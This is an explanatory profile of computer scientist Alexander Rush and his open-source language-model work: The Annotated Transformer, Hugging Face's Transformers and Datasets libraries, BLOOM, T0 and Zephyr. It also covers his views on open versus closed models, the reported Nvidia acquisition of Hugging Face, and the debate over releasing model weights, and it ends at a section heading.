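# Alexander Rush on open models, open-source tools and Hugging Face

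## Who is Alexander Rush, and why does he publish code with his research?

Alexander "Sasha" Rush is a computer scientist who works on language models, programs that learn to predict and produce text by training on very large collections of it. He thinks researchers should release code that other people can run, read and change, because without it students and colleagues struggle to repeat published results. He described his research group on his old Harvard page as "naturally system builders" who wanted their work to be "replicable and hackable".

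Rush graduated from Harvard in 2007, spent two years as an engineer at Facebook, and finished a doctorate at MIT in 2014. After a postdoctoral fellowship at Facebook's AI laboratory, he returned to Harvard as an assistant professor. His Harvard CV dates the appointment to 2015, but his 2026 homepage lists him as a professor from 2016 to 2026. He moved to Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, in July 2019, according to The Org's *Sasha Rush*, a third-party profile. He also joined Hugging Face, a start-up that builds free machine-learning software and hosts models and datasets, and stayed until 2024. Rush says he joined in 2019, while The Org gives February 2020. He then helped train the Composer coding models at Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, where he started in February 2025 according to The Org. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14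 August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and Rush left on 24 August.

Rush's opinions are scattered across interviews, talks, papers and short blog posts. He does not seem to have written a long essay on openness, and his homepage includes the line "One day I will blog more." The fullest account of his views on research code is an October 2022 interview with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts, recorded for the podcast of a course on natural language understanding (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode*). FOSDEM's *Alexander Rush* lists a talk on translation hardware and software at the open-source conference's 2020 edition. A later interview, The Information Bottleneck's *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)* (2026), is mainly about coding tools. His interview answers are looser than a written argument, and he qualifies some of them with "I'm not sure."

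### Open, open-weight and closed models

A developer can release more than code with a language model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the training data and code are public. Kimi K3, from China, is a current example. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that AI model costs had pushed the gross margin of Harvey, a legal software company, from about 50% to minus 50% by June. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3.

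An open-source model, in the stricter sense used here, comes with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data for others to study or rebuild it. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, are open-source in this sense. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a product or a programming interface. Cursor's Composer 2, which Rush worked on, is a closed model.

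People often say "open" for all of this except the last. The difference matters for reproducibility, the ability of other researchers to repeat the work and get the same result. A researcher who has only the weights can test the finished model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

### OpenNMT and *The Annotated Transformer*

Rush's early releases were tools such as OpenNMT, a toolkit for neural machine translation that he and four coauthors presented in 2017. Users could train a network on pairs of sentences in two languages, then use it to translate new text. Rush's Harvard CV lists software libraries alongside papers and talks. In it, he reported that over 200 publications had used OpenNMT and that commercial translation providers such as Systran had deployed it.

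His next project grew out of that one. In 2017 researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the neural network design on which most language models are now built. The Transformer substantially improved on the best existing translation results, so a translation toolkit needed to include it. Rush told Potts that he found the paper quite clear, though it assumed a good deal of background in language processing. Google's accompanying code was powerful, but its style was tied to Google's own infrastructure, and he found it very difficult to read. He therefore wrote his own version for OpenNMT, then removed everything to do with managing and training models, leaving only the core of the paper.

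The result was *The Annotated Transformer* (2018), a blog post on the site of his research group, Harvard NLP. It reprints most of the Google paper, in a slightly different order, with the matching code under each passage, about 400 lines in all. Readers can run the whole post as a notebook. The code is in PyTorch, then a new programming library for neural networks. Rush has called PyTorch "revelatory" because it let him write programs that looked like the mathematics he had in mind. He borrowed the alternation of text and code from "literate programming", a style he knew from blog posts by Haskell programmers, and the name from *The Annotated Alice*, an edition of *Alice in Wonderland* with notes on its jokes and songs. According to his CV, the post had over 60,000 views in about a year.

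Rush explained his reasons in a short workshop paper that July, *The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018). When a paper reports a major improvement, many groups try to reproduce the numbers independently, which he observed "is often a struggle". Deep learning had made this worse because training takes a long time and small mistakes can cause major problems. He was as worried about teaching as about scores, because a student who cannot reproduce a published result has trouble learning from it. He also wanted to encourage researchers to consider presenting new results in the paper's format, which interleaves text with working code.

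Such a rebuild adds details that even a clear paper can leave out. Near the end of the model code, Rush sets the starting values of the weights by a particular rule, and a comment beside the line reads "This was important from their code." A reader of the equations alone would not have known to do this. Rebuilding the model also means deciding how to lay out the numbers, and a mistake there is much harder to notice.

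The Transformer's central operation, attention, lets the model draw on other words in a sentence while it processes one of them. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and uses these to take an average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

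Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, dₖ is the length of one key, and softmax is the step that makes proportions out of scores. Multi-head attention does this several times side by side, each time on a different, shorter set of numbers, and joins the results:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head₁, …, head₈) Wᴼ

In the original model, each word has 512 numbers, split equally among the eight heads, 64 each. In the formula, Wᴼ is a final matrix of weights. The formula doesn't specify how to arrange these numbers in a tensor, the many-dimensional grid PyTorch uses to store them. In the current version of Harvard NLP's post *The Annotated Transformer*, the code divides the grid by word, then by head, and then swaps those two dimensions so that every head gets a piece of every word. A programmer might be tempted to skip the swap by dividing the grid by head first and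 then by word.

Take a sentence of two words, a and b, with four numbers each, and two heads:

| Order of division | Head 1 receives | Head 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| Word, then head, then swap (correct) | (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) | (a₃, a₄) and (b₃, b₄) |
| Head, then word (wrong) | (a₁, a₂) and (a₃, a₄) | (b₁, b₂) and (b₃, b₄) |

Both grids are two by two by two, so the later lines work with either one and PyTorch raises no error. But in the wrong version, head 1 compares one half of a with the other half of a, and head 2 does the same with b. Neither head compares the two words, which was the purpose of attention. The program will still train, but the model won't be a Transformer. Rush told Potts that with this formula he had seen "every mistake made of permuting tensors in the wrong direction." A reader who has working code beside the equation can check her own arrangement against the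 code.

He had seen the same problem when grading homework for a large machine learning course. Many of the mistakes were dimensions in the wrong order, and students tried one combination after another until something ran. Potts recognized this from his own students, who hand in programs with four or five unnecessary swaps.

Rush proposed naming the dimensions. His blog post *Tensor Considered Harmful* showed a function that rotates a stack of images by swapping its second and third dimensions. Given a single image instead of a stack, the function swaps width with colour and raises no error. If the dimensions are called "height" and "width", the programmer can no longer confuse them by miscounting. Rush built a prototype library and rewrote several standard models with it, but said in *Tensor Considered Harmful Pt. 2* that he was not sure he was "completely convinced". PyTorch nevertheless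 adopted named tensors, and *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2021) extended the names to mathematical notation, so that readers of a paper need not keep track of the order either.

### Code in papers, research groups and careers

Some readers of *The Annotated Transformer* told Rush that people should just write papers like that. Rush only partly agreed. He told Potts in 2022 that code goes out of date quickly and mixes library-specific decisions into the description of the idea. He called his view "relatively conservative" and said that mathematics works well and code can go in an appendix. He attributed this partly to his training in parsing and graphical models, where a formula can specify exactly what a system computes without prescribing the steps, and he granted that this matters less for neural networks.

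Potts was more inclined to show the code, since that is what everyone is working with anyway. He said his group spends much of its time turning existing code into mathematics, and readers then have to work out from the mathematics what the code must have been. He had found the Transformer paper's diagram confusing until Rush's version showed him what the units were and how they fitted together. But he accepted the point about code going stale.

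The post's history supports Rush on that point. The 2018 page now opens with a notice directing readers to a new version for modern PyTorch. Some of the old commands have changed, and the newer notebook lists the exact versions it needs of several libraries, while the equations are the same in both. Printing code next to an equation also doesn't guarantee that the two agree. The Google paper applies a step called layer normalization after adding a layer's input back to its output; Rush's code applies it to the input, before the layer runs. A comment in the newer version notes the change, made "for code simplicity". So his preference for mathematics in the body of a paper and code behind it seems right, provided the code is published. It is a partial retreat from his position in 2018, when he encouraged others to consider the format for new work, though even then he called it an experiment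 and wrote that it was "not always possible".

Rush did want research groups to bring more software engineering into how they were run. In industry, a colleague normally reads a programmer's changes before they go into the shared code. Rush told Potts that this practice, called code review, was the best way he knew for people to improve their writing, and that groups should do it for code and do something equivalent for papers. He already supervised students in a similar way. He left them fairly free to choose their projects but went through the execution so closely that one of them called him a "research compiler", after the program that reads source code and reports errors line by line.

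Rush was more discouraging about large software projects. When he was a graduate student, the standard libraries in his field took dozens of people to write. Then, from about 2014 to 2018, a few hundred lines of good code could match the best systems available, and an academic could turn research code into a solid tool with a few extra hours of work. OpenNMT dates from those years. By 2022 deep learning engineering had become a separate profession, and he said he would not recommend that a graduate student try to compete with those engineers by writing production code. He allowed for exceptions when a new idea comes along, such as image generation by diffusion, where people were then building impressive things with very little code.

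That advice also bears on careers, because universities have not always rewarded software. While Rush was applying for academic jobs, people discouraged him from work that was not directly academic. He made his software count by submitting it to the demonstration tracks of language processing conferences, which turn a tool into a publication, and by using open-source projects in his courses, so that they counted towards his teaching. When Cornell Tech considers a candidate for tenure, it also reviews their engagement outside the university, and collects letters from people who use, for instance, the candidate's open-source tools. Rush thought the field as a whole could do more to reward such work. Credit cannot be his only motive, though, since he also told Potts that his libraries and blog posts almost always got in the way of writing grant applications, and called the habit "a pathology".

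Potts said that researchers used to undervalue the people who made datasets, and that a concerted effort, including best-paper awards for datasets, had changed this. Software had not come as far. People cited Hugging Face's Transformers library more reliably than they had cited such tools a decade earlier, but Potts suspected that he himself had often failed to cite PyTorch. Rush agreed but said the bigger problem was sustaining the tools. PyTorch was run within Facebook, Hugging Face was a start-up, and he guessed that not many people were working on software the whole field had come to depend on.

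## What did the Transformers and Datasets libraries do, and what was Rush's part in them?

In 2018 Google released BERT, a Transformer it had trained to fill in words missing from a very large collection of text. Rush explained in a 2020 interview with the podcast Practical AI that the idea of this stage, called pretraining, is to give a model a task it can't do without learning something about language, then train it on as much text as possible. Anyone who has the weights can then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a small set of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked good or bad. Rush said fine-tuning might take a couple of hours and some graphics processors.

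Reusing models this way was still awkward in 2019, because each laboratory published its model with its own code, written for whichever framework it preferred. Google's BERT code ran on TensorFlow, but many researchers worked in PyTorch. Rush remembered "a kind of rush to port BERT" when the paper came out. He was working on a PyTorch version at his own pace when Hugging Face, then a chatbot company, published one. Anyone who wanted to compare BERT with the next model had to rewrite that model's code too.

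Hugging Face's version grew into the Transformers library. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019) described the library in *Transformers* as a way to open these advances to more people. They presented an expanded version of the paper in November 2020 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

### A tokenizer, a Transformer and a head

Every model in the library has three parts. The tokenizer splits text into pieces, such as words or fragments of words, and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The Transformer turns each number into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the piece in its context. The head uses the vectors to produce the output for a particular task.

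| Head | Input | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁ | the next piece, xₙ | Generating text |
| Sequence classification | x₁, …, x_N | one label from a set C | Judging whether a review is favourable |
| Token classification | x₁, …, x_N | N labels from C, one per piece | Finding names |
| Question answering | a question and a passage | a stretch of the passage | Looking up an answer |

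A head can be very small. To sort reviews into good and bad, it can take one vector h for the whole review and compute softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the head's weights. In the smaller of Google's two original BERT models, h has 768 numbers, so a head with two labels needs 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 weights, compared with about 110 million in the Transformer beneath it. A user who keeps the Transformer and changes the head therefore reuses nearly all the pretrained weights.

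All the models share the attention step that Rush had explained in *The Annotated Transformer*, but they differ in how they mark word positions and which words they hide during training. Hugging Face's engineers mostly gave each model its own file and kept close to the original developers' code. This repeats some code across files, but a researcher can read or change one model without first understanding the rest.

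### Changing a model by changing its name

The Hub stores the weights, and each model there has a name. Wolf and colleagues used FlauBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on French, to show how a user loads one. With the name on a line of its own, the program is:

```
name = "flaubert/flaubert_base_uncased"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(name)
```

The library looks up the name, finds out which design the model uses, builds that network, fills it with the downloaded weights and keeps a copy for next time. To try CamemBERT, a French model from another group, the user changes only the first line, to `name = "camembert-base"`. The two models split French text differently and run on different code, but the "Auto" commands select the right code for each.

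Both commands need the same model name. If she changed only the model, the old tokenizer might turn "chat" into 812, which stood for "rue" in the new model's vocabulary. The program might crash, or it might run on the wrong words without an error message, the sort of silent mistake Rush had seen in students' attention code.

She still has to fine-tune each model on her own examples, because these lines load a Transformer without a head for her task, and a new head starts with random weights. But she can use the same script, examples and test for both. A difference in their scores then can't come from two programmers' separate rewrites, though it may still come from chance or from settings that suit one model better.

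### What people did with it

By mid-2020 the Hub held 2,097 models from users, and more than 400 people outside Hugging Face had contributed to the library. The graph of the library's use on GitHub, the code-sharing site, had gone from nothing to about 30,000, and Rush told Practical AI that it "kind of blows me away."

Wolf and colleagues gave three examples of how people used the library. The Allen Institute for AI used the Hub to distribute SciBERT, a model it had pretrained for scientific text, as part of a challenge on COVID-19 research. Researchers at New York University built a framework called Jiant on the library to fine-tune and compare many models. Plotly, which makes data dashboards, wanted to summarize documents, so it found a small ready-made model on the Hub and ran it without further training. Wolf and colleagues chose these examples themselves, so the examples show some uses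 of the library but not how well it served people in general. They match the three groups Rush described in the interview: architects who build new models, trainers who adapt them, and end users who only want the output.

A common interface also let people write a tool once and use it on many models. Rush mentioned one program that visualized a model's internal structure and another, from an outside project, that generated adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Visitors to a model's page could type in text and see the result without installing anything.

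The paper by Wolf and colleagues won EMNLP's award for Best Demonstration Paper, according to EMNLP 2020's *Best Paper Awards* (2020). The demonstration chairs, Schlangen and Liu (2020), picked the winner directly. They had accepted 29 of 81 valid submissions to the track. Rush had used this kind of track to get academic credit for software. The ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists the paper as an "Honorable Demonstration Paper", but the organizers' page is the better authority on what they awarded.

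The library's main contribution to reproducibility is that two people can start from the same weights and tokenizer, so one can run a fine-tuning script that the other published. It doesn't help them repeat the pretraining, because users upload only a tokenizer, a Transformer and a head, which they may have trained with entirely different software. The Hub gives each model a page with room for a "model card" on its training data, known biases and other properties, but in the 2020 design the card was optional. If a developer left it blank, a reader who suspected that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining had little chance of finding out.

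### The same approach for data

Rush said the library's example programs contained a lot of custom code just to read in their data. Thomas Wolf, the first author of the Transformers paper, had become "very passionate" about open datasets and built a separate library for them. At the time of the interview, it was called NLP and offered almost 150 datasets. Hugging Face later renamed it Datasets.

*Datasets* (Lhoest, Villanova del Moral et al., 2021) describes a library meant to let people use many datasets without a separate interface for each, and to let everyone using the same dataset know that they have exactly the same version. The library began as a copy of Google's TensorFlow Datasets but later diverged from it, and it doesn't tie users to TensorFlow or any other framework.

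To get BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, a user writes `load_dataset("boolq")`. The library downloads the files from wherever their authors host them. It then runs a builder, a short program that a contributor wrote for that dataset, to convert the files into a table whose columns have fixed types, such as text for the question and true or false for the answer. The library saves the table on disk in the Apache Arrow format.

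This format lets a dataset exceed the computer's memory. A program ordinarily loads a whole file into memory before working on it. With Arrow, the library can "memory-map" the file instead. The program addresses the table as if all of it were in memory, and the operating system fetches only the parts the program reads. If a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has a 200-gigabyte table on its disk, and training reads 32 rows at a time, the laptop needs to fetch little more than those rows at each step. The library also stores the results of processing, so a user needs to tokenize the table only once. If a dataset is too large for the disk, the library can stream it and process each batch as it arrives.

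Each dataset has a page with tags for language, task and licence. In 2021 a search for question-answering datasets in Spanish returned seven. The page also has a "data card" that the contributor fills in by hand, with sections on personal information, social biases, and differences between the training and test portions. Users can correct the card later, which matters because flaws often come to light only after years of use, as when researchers find accidental patterns that let a model guess the answers.

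Lhoest and colleagues counted 681 datasets in the library after a year of development. Many came from a public event at which 285 people contributed dataset builders. The participants spoke many languages, so the collection included data in many languages. The organizers of GEM, a workshop on text generation, used the library for a shared task, in which research groups test their systems on the same problems. The shared task covered 12 tasks with inputs ranging from tables to news articles, and entrants could load any of them with one line of code. EleutherAI, a group building open models, used the library in a test program with nearly 100 tasks.

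Datasets helps reproducibility most on shared tasks, because everyone gets the same examples, divided in the same way. It could also standardize the scoring. But in 2021 it did not host most of the raw data. If an author took a dataset down, Hugging Face kept no central copy, so other people lost access to it and could no longer repeat experiments that relied on it, even if they knew which version had been used.

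### Adviser and coauthor

Rush started neither library. He told Practical AI that he had watched from outside as Hugging Face turned from chatbots to open-source tools, and had joined because he was "such a fan". He had competing libraries of his own and thought the company was doing the job much better than he was. When he said this, he had been at Hugging Face for about eight months, which supports his own date for joining over The Org's.

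Rush is last of the 22 authors on the Transformers paper and 31st of 32 on the Datasets paper, where Wolf is last. In this field the last place often goes to a senior researcher who guided the work, but the order of names doesn't show what anyone did. The Datasets paper lists Quentin Lhoest and Albert Villanova del Moral as lead maintainers, Wolf as the library's creator, and three people as independent contributors, but it gives no such role for Rush. Its long list of acknowledged contributors includes the name "Sasha Rush", so he probably added something to the project directly, though the list doesn't specify what.

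When Potts asked Rush in 2022 what he did from day to day at Hugging Face, Rush said that he mostly worked with teams and that his "biggest value-add is to help organize presentation of work". When a team was writing a paper, he would sit in and advise on what it should be about, which experiments to run and what to include. He also acted as an intermediary between the company's open-source and research sides. He thought "mentor" was a little strong for this, but accepted the description after Potts said it sounded like mentoring to him.

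That work was more than polishing, because a widely used library is not in itself a research finding, and someone has to decide what a paper about it should tell other researchers. Rush told Potts that people in industry who start doing research often struggle to work out what a research question is, even when their problems are good ones. No available account credits him with designing the libraries.

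### Who will keep the tools going?

In 2022 Rush worried about tools that depended on a start-up and on Facebook. He knew how small the teams could be, having estimated in 2020 that 15 to 20 people at Hugging Face worked mainly or entirely on open-source tools. The company had several hundred staff by 2022, but it still had to find a way to pay them. Rush thought most start-ups probably shouldn't do research, because at a start-up you have to "figure out who you are or make money". Hugging Face last raised money in 2023, in a $235 million round, according to Fortune (2026).

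On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to shares meant to keep employees from leaving. Much now depends on the company. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), the Hub has more than 3 million models, over 1,400 times as many as in 2020, along with 500,000 datasets and more than 18 million users.

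Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that users could choose their own frameworks, cloud providers and chips, without needing Nvidia's hardware to build on the platform or deploy from it. He also pointed out that Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models.

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described Nvidia as using its money to tighten its grip on the software that AI developers depend on. Fortune suggested a more ordinary motive, that Hugging Face could give Nvidia an outlet for cloud computing capacity it had guaranteed but not used. Only months before the deal, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia to protect its neutrality, according to parsers.vc's *Hugging Face Prioritizes Openness, Rejects Nvidia's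 $500M Bid* (2026), an item on a start-up news aggregator.

noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* raises a more technical objection, that the promises are in a blog post and the library's code has one default address for downloads. When the user in the French example types a model's name, her computer goes to the Hub unless she has set it to look elsewhere. This seems the more serious concern. Both libraries have an Apache 2.0 licence, so if a future owner neglected them, other programmers could copy the code and continue the work, but it would be harder to replace the service that stores 3 million models and distributes them for free. Nvidia can afford to run that service, which answers part of Rush's worry, but users would still depend on one company's willingness to do it.

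American regulators are asking similar questions. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote on 28 October that the Justice Department wanted to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. The next day 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, reported that the department had so far announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review.

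As of 4 December the deal needed regulators' approval, and Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Huang had left his post on 12 November and returned on 1 December, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the upheaval had not stopped the plan. Rush does not appear to have commented publicly on the sale.

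## What has Rush said about open and closed language models?

Rush's clearest statement about who should be able to build language models comes from his 2022 interview with Potts. That year Hugging Face and hundreds of outside researchers had released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, or weights. Rush said that training a model of that size "might just be outside the scope of something academics can do", and the engineering had gone beyond his own expertise. But he thought it "really important that it not just be something large companies can do". He suggested that an "intermediate organization" could bring together people with the right expertise to do it.

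Potts was sure that universities had the talent or could train it, and asked what was stopping them. Rush said he was "not totally sure". One obstacle was computing power. The project had applied to the French government and received about a year's access to a large supercomputer, worth "a lot of money, not an intractable amount of money". Another was coordination, because people had to agree on which model to train and how cautious to be, and whole teams had to collect and check the data. He then conceded that there was "no inherent reason why this couldn't be done in academia". His case for an intermediate organization therefore depends on who can organize the work, since universities could do it if someone brought them together.

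Stanford, where Potts works, had once planned to build its own version of GPT-3, OpenAI's closed 2020 model, but dropped the idea. Potts thought incentives were part of the reason, since doctoral students shouldn't spend their whole PhD tending a training run. Rush asked whether Stanford should have tried anyway. Potts replied that someone had needed to counter OpenAI when only it had such models, but that several other models now existed. Rush added another, Facebook's OPT.

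He didn't explain why companies shouldn't be the only ones, but other answers suggest a reason. He called industry's work on deep learning remarkable but "extremely narrow", and said that Facebook was not Bell Labs, the telephone company's laboratory that worked across many sciences. He also thought that building very large models makes developers cautious because they have to plan years ahead. He had bet Jonathan Frankle of Harvard that the Transformer would no longer dominate the field on 1 January 2027, but expected to lose because of this caution.

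A public project can be just as cautious. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) write in *BLOOM* that they kept to model families already known to scale well. They did not consider state-space models, the type that had prompted Rush's bet, because these did worse on language at the time. An organization of the kind Rush wanted may let more people help build large models without widening the range of designs they try.

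### How BigScience trained BLOOM

Rush's example of such an organization was BigScience, the research collaboration that produced BLOOM. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) trace it to conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two French public bodies that build and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. Companies were training most large models privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might harm. BigScience set out to train one in the open. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds of them, from 38 countries, contributed directly. They divided the work among 30 groups, which covered subjects from engineering to law.

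Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, or 1.08 million processor hours. A laboratory with a single eight-processor machine would need about 15 years to supply that many hours. One or two processors failed each week, so the team saved its progress every three hours. BigScience also published a log of the problems it encountered, so anyone building a similar model has the kind of practical detail that Rush had to find in Google's code for *The Annotated Transformer*.

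BLOOM's training text came to 1.6 terabytes in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The team began with eight widely spoken languages. Any three participants fluent in another could add it, if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. This kept out languages nobody on the project could check. English makes up about 30% of the data, while Twi, a language of Ghana, has little more than a megabyte. On a standard translation score out of 100, BLOOM got 45.0 translating English into French and 2.6 translating English into Yoruba.

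BigScience asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission to use their text, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could trace them. It could share only 223 of the 498 parts of the collection, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original holders. Researchers who needed more could apply to join the project's work on the data. Rush praised BigScience for making its data decisions in "an open and replicable manner". That describes the decisions fairly, but the limits on sharing mean that an outsider still can't download the full collection and repeat the training.

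The code has an ordinary open-source licence, Apache 2.0. The weights are free under a separate licence with 13 restrictions on use, which also apply to models derived from BLOOM. Le Scao and colleagues call BLOOM "open-access". At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 352 gigabytes, so a user needs at least five of the 80-gigabyte processors that BigScience trained on to hold them.

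Rush contributed substantially to the project but did not lead it. He is one of 35 "major contributors", people who were essential to BLOOM or spent more than a fifth of their time on BigScience. He also appears in the group that wrote and reviewed prompts, the instructions given to a model, but not in the groups for data, engineering or organization. He told Potts that he didn't want to take any credit for the data governance because he "wasn't really involved".

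### T0 and Zephyr

In 2020, Rush told Practical AI that OpenAI was less interested in fine-tuning a model for each task than in using it directly, with few or no examples. He called this a "crazier idea" and was noncommittal about whether it would work. The work on prompts later led to a smaller model, T0, which addressed that question.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), Sanh, Webson and colleagues, with Rush as last author, tested whether a model much smaller than GPT-3 could learn to do tasks it had not practised by training on many others. Volunteers rewrote existing datasets as plain English requests, so that a row of film-review data might become a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. The team trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on some kinds of task and tested it on other kinds. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 test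 datasets, though GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. The team released the models and the prompts.

The T0 team started from T5, which Google had pretrained and released, so Google had already paid for the most expensive stage. T0 therefore did not show that a group of researchers could do everything GPT-3's developers had done.

Zephyr, a chat model from October 2023, depended on companies in more ways. Rush is 13th of the paper's 14 authors. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on about 200,000 conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They then used a collection of prompts, each with four answers scored by GPT-4, to train the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over one of the other three. A training run took two to four hours on 16 processors, and the team released its code, models and data.

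On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which is ten times larger, scored 6.86, and GPT-4 itself scored 8.99. Since GPT-4 had also rated the training answers, part of Zephyr's result may reflect how well it had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Zephyr was much worse than the closed models at mathematics and coding. Anyone can rerun Zephyr's training from the saved data, but collecting new ratings of the same kind requires OpenAI to keep offering the same version of GPT-4.

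### Keeping up with closed models

In 2022, Rush told Potts that he didn't know what Google's closed model PaLM was like, but had seen enough published examples to think that its behaviour was "noticeably more wild even than GPT-3". Examples chosen by a developer can show that a model is capable of something, but not how often it fails, and outsiders who have only those examples can't try the same request in different words.

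Rush wondered whether some organization would have to train a bigger open model every year to keep up with PaLM and its successors. Potts pointed out that the quality and variety of the data mattered as well as the model's size. Rush agreed, and said that replication would therefore require very large, high-quality datasets as well as computing power, and that both take a great deal of work.

Rush saw the appeal of models that people use through a programming interface. For years he had told journalists with a pile of court records that they would have to label data and train a model. If they could pay $10 and type in what they wanted, he said, it was hard not to be excited. As a researcher he was less happy. Posters about prompts at a 2022 conference had left him "relatively depressed", because researchers seemed to have become "clients to the model", trying to work out how to talk to it.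 He was speaking of prompting in general, which open models also need, although researchers can also look at an open model's weights when it gives a strange answer.

The race to build bigger models changed sooner than his question suggested. While BLOOM was training, other researchers published new estimates of how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, and the team added 25 billion tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer splits text. That brought the total to 366 billion, only about two for each parameter. A year later, Tunstall and colleagues could point to small open models that had become much better through training on far more text. Open developers had to keep training new models, but they didn't have to make each one bigger than the last.

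Most of those developers were companies. The open models that Tunstall and colleagues listed came from Meta, Mistral, MosaicML, Together AI and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. Rush had hoped that large companies would not remain the only ones building such models. They no longer were, but start-ups had done more to bring this about than projects like BigScience.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which gave outsiders a new kind of model to replicate. It worked through a problem at length before answering, and it did better when it had more time. The extra computing is called test-time compute because it happens when someone uses the model. A simple version is to make many attempts and choose among them. If a model solves a problem on one try in five, ten independent tries will include a correct answer about 89% of the time, though you still need a way to pick it out. OpenAI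 said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, but it didn't publish the method.

In their talk *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, Rush and Daniel Ritter tried to work out how OpenAI might have built o1. Rush's accompanying reading list, *awesome-o1*, covers papers "presumed to be related" to the model. *o1: A Technical Primer*, an Alignment Forum post that followed the talk, considers four hypotheses about how o1 works. Rush could look for methods that would produce similar behaviour, but he could not confirm which one OpenAI had used, whereas he could check his version of the Transformer against Google's paper and code.

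Test-time compute also gave people without a giant cluster something to study. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* presents it as a complement to pretraining, at a time when ever larger models were becoming prohibitively expensive. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and Rush made a video about DeepSeek in early 2025. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*. The lower price helps explain why developers took an interest.

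By late 2026 people were arguing about whether open models had caught up in reinforcement learning. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the host objected that no open-weight model had been given as much of it as the leading closed ones. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, replied that the gap had narrowed considerably. Goodfire had repeated one of its techniques on models the size of Kimi K3 and GLM, both Chinese. Balsam was giving his judgement, not a measurement, but his company works with these models directly. His reply also suggests that somebody does have to keep training new open models, which was Rush's question, and that Chinese companies now do much of it.

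### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can take them back. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block an account or correct a fault for every user at once. People who download an open model can run it where the developer can't see and ignore any later correction.

Users can also train an open model further, which may remove any safeguards it had. Zephyr's training took a few hours on 16 processors, which gives some idea of how little computing a small team needs to change a model's behaviour, although that team wanted to make its model more helpful. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had not considered whether Zephyr produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice, and left this for future work. BLOOM's licence deals with misuse more directly by forbidding some uses, but it cannot prevent them, and only gives BigScience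 grounds to complain if it learns of a violation.

The best reply is that open weights make little difference to someone planning harm if they could get the same help from a closed model or a search engine. Open weights also greatly help independent researchers, who can examine a model without its developer's permission, as Goodfire does. The DeepLearning.AI article argues separately that if the United States holds back open models, businesses will use Chinese ones instead. That may be true, but it concerns competition and doesn't solve the problem of recall.

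The reply works well for a model like Zephyr, which was clearly weaker than GPT-4. It works less well for open models that keep up with closed ones, as Rush wanted in 2022, because a strong open model might give help that the developers of closed models deliberately block.

Rush does not appear to have publicly addressed the risks of releasing model weights. He told Potts that he expected realistic generated video to be "pretty upending" and that he had trouble remembering that a video might not be real, but he didn't connect this with the release of weights. His February 2024 interview on The Gradient Podcast included about two minutes on controllability and safety, and its discussion of open source was mostly about PyTorch and other programming libraries. He also took part in Robust Intelligence's fireside chat *Open Source LLMs*, which covered the challenges and good engineering practice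 of building with open models.

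## How does his work on Cursor's Composer models bear on his case for openness?

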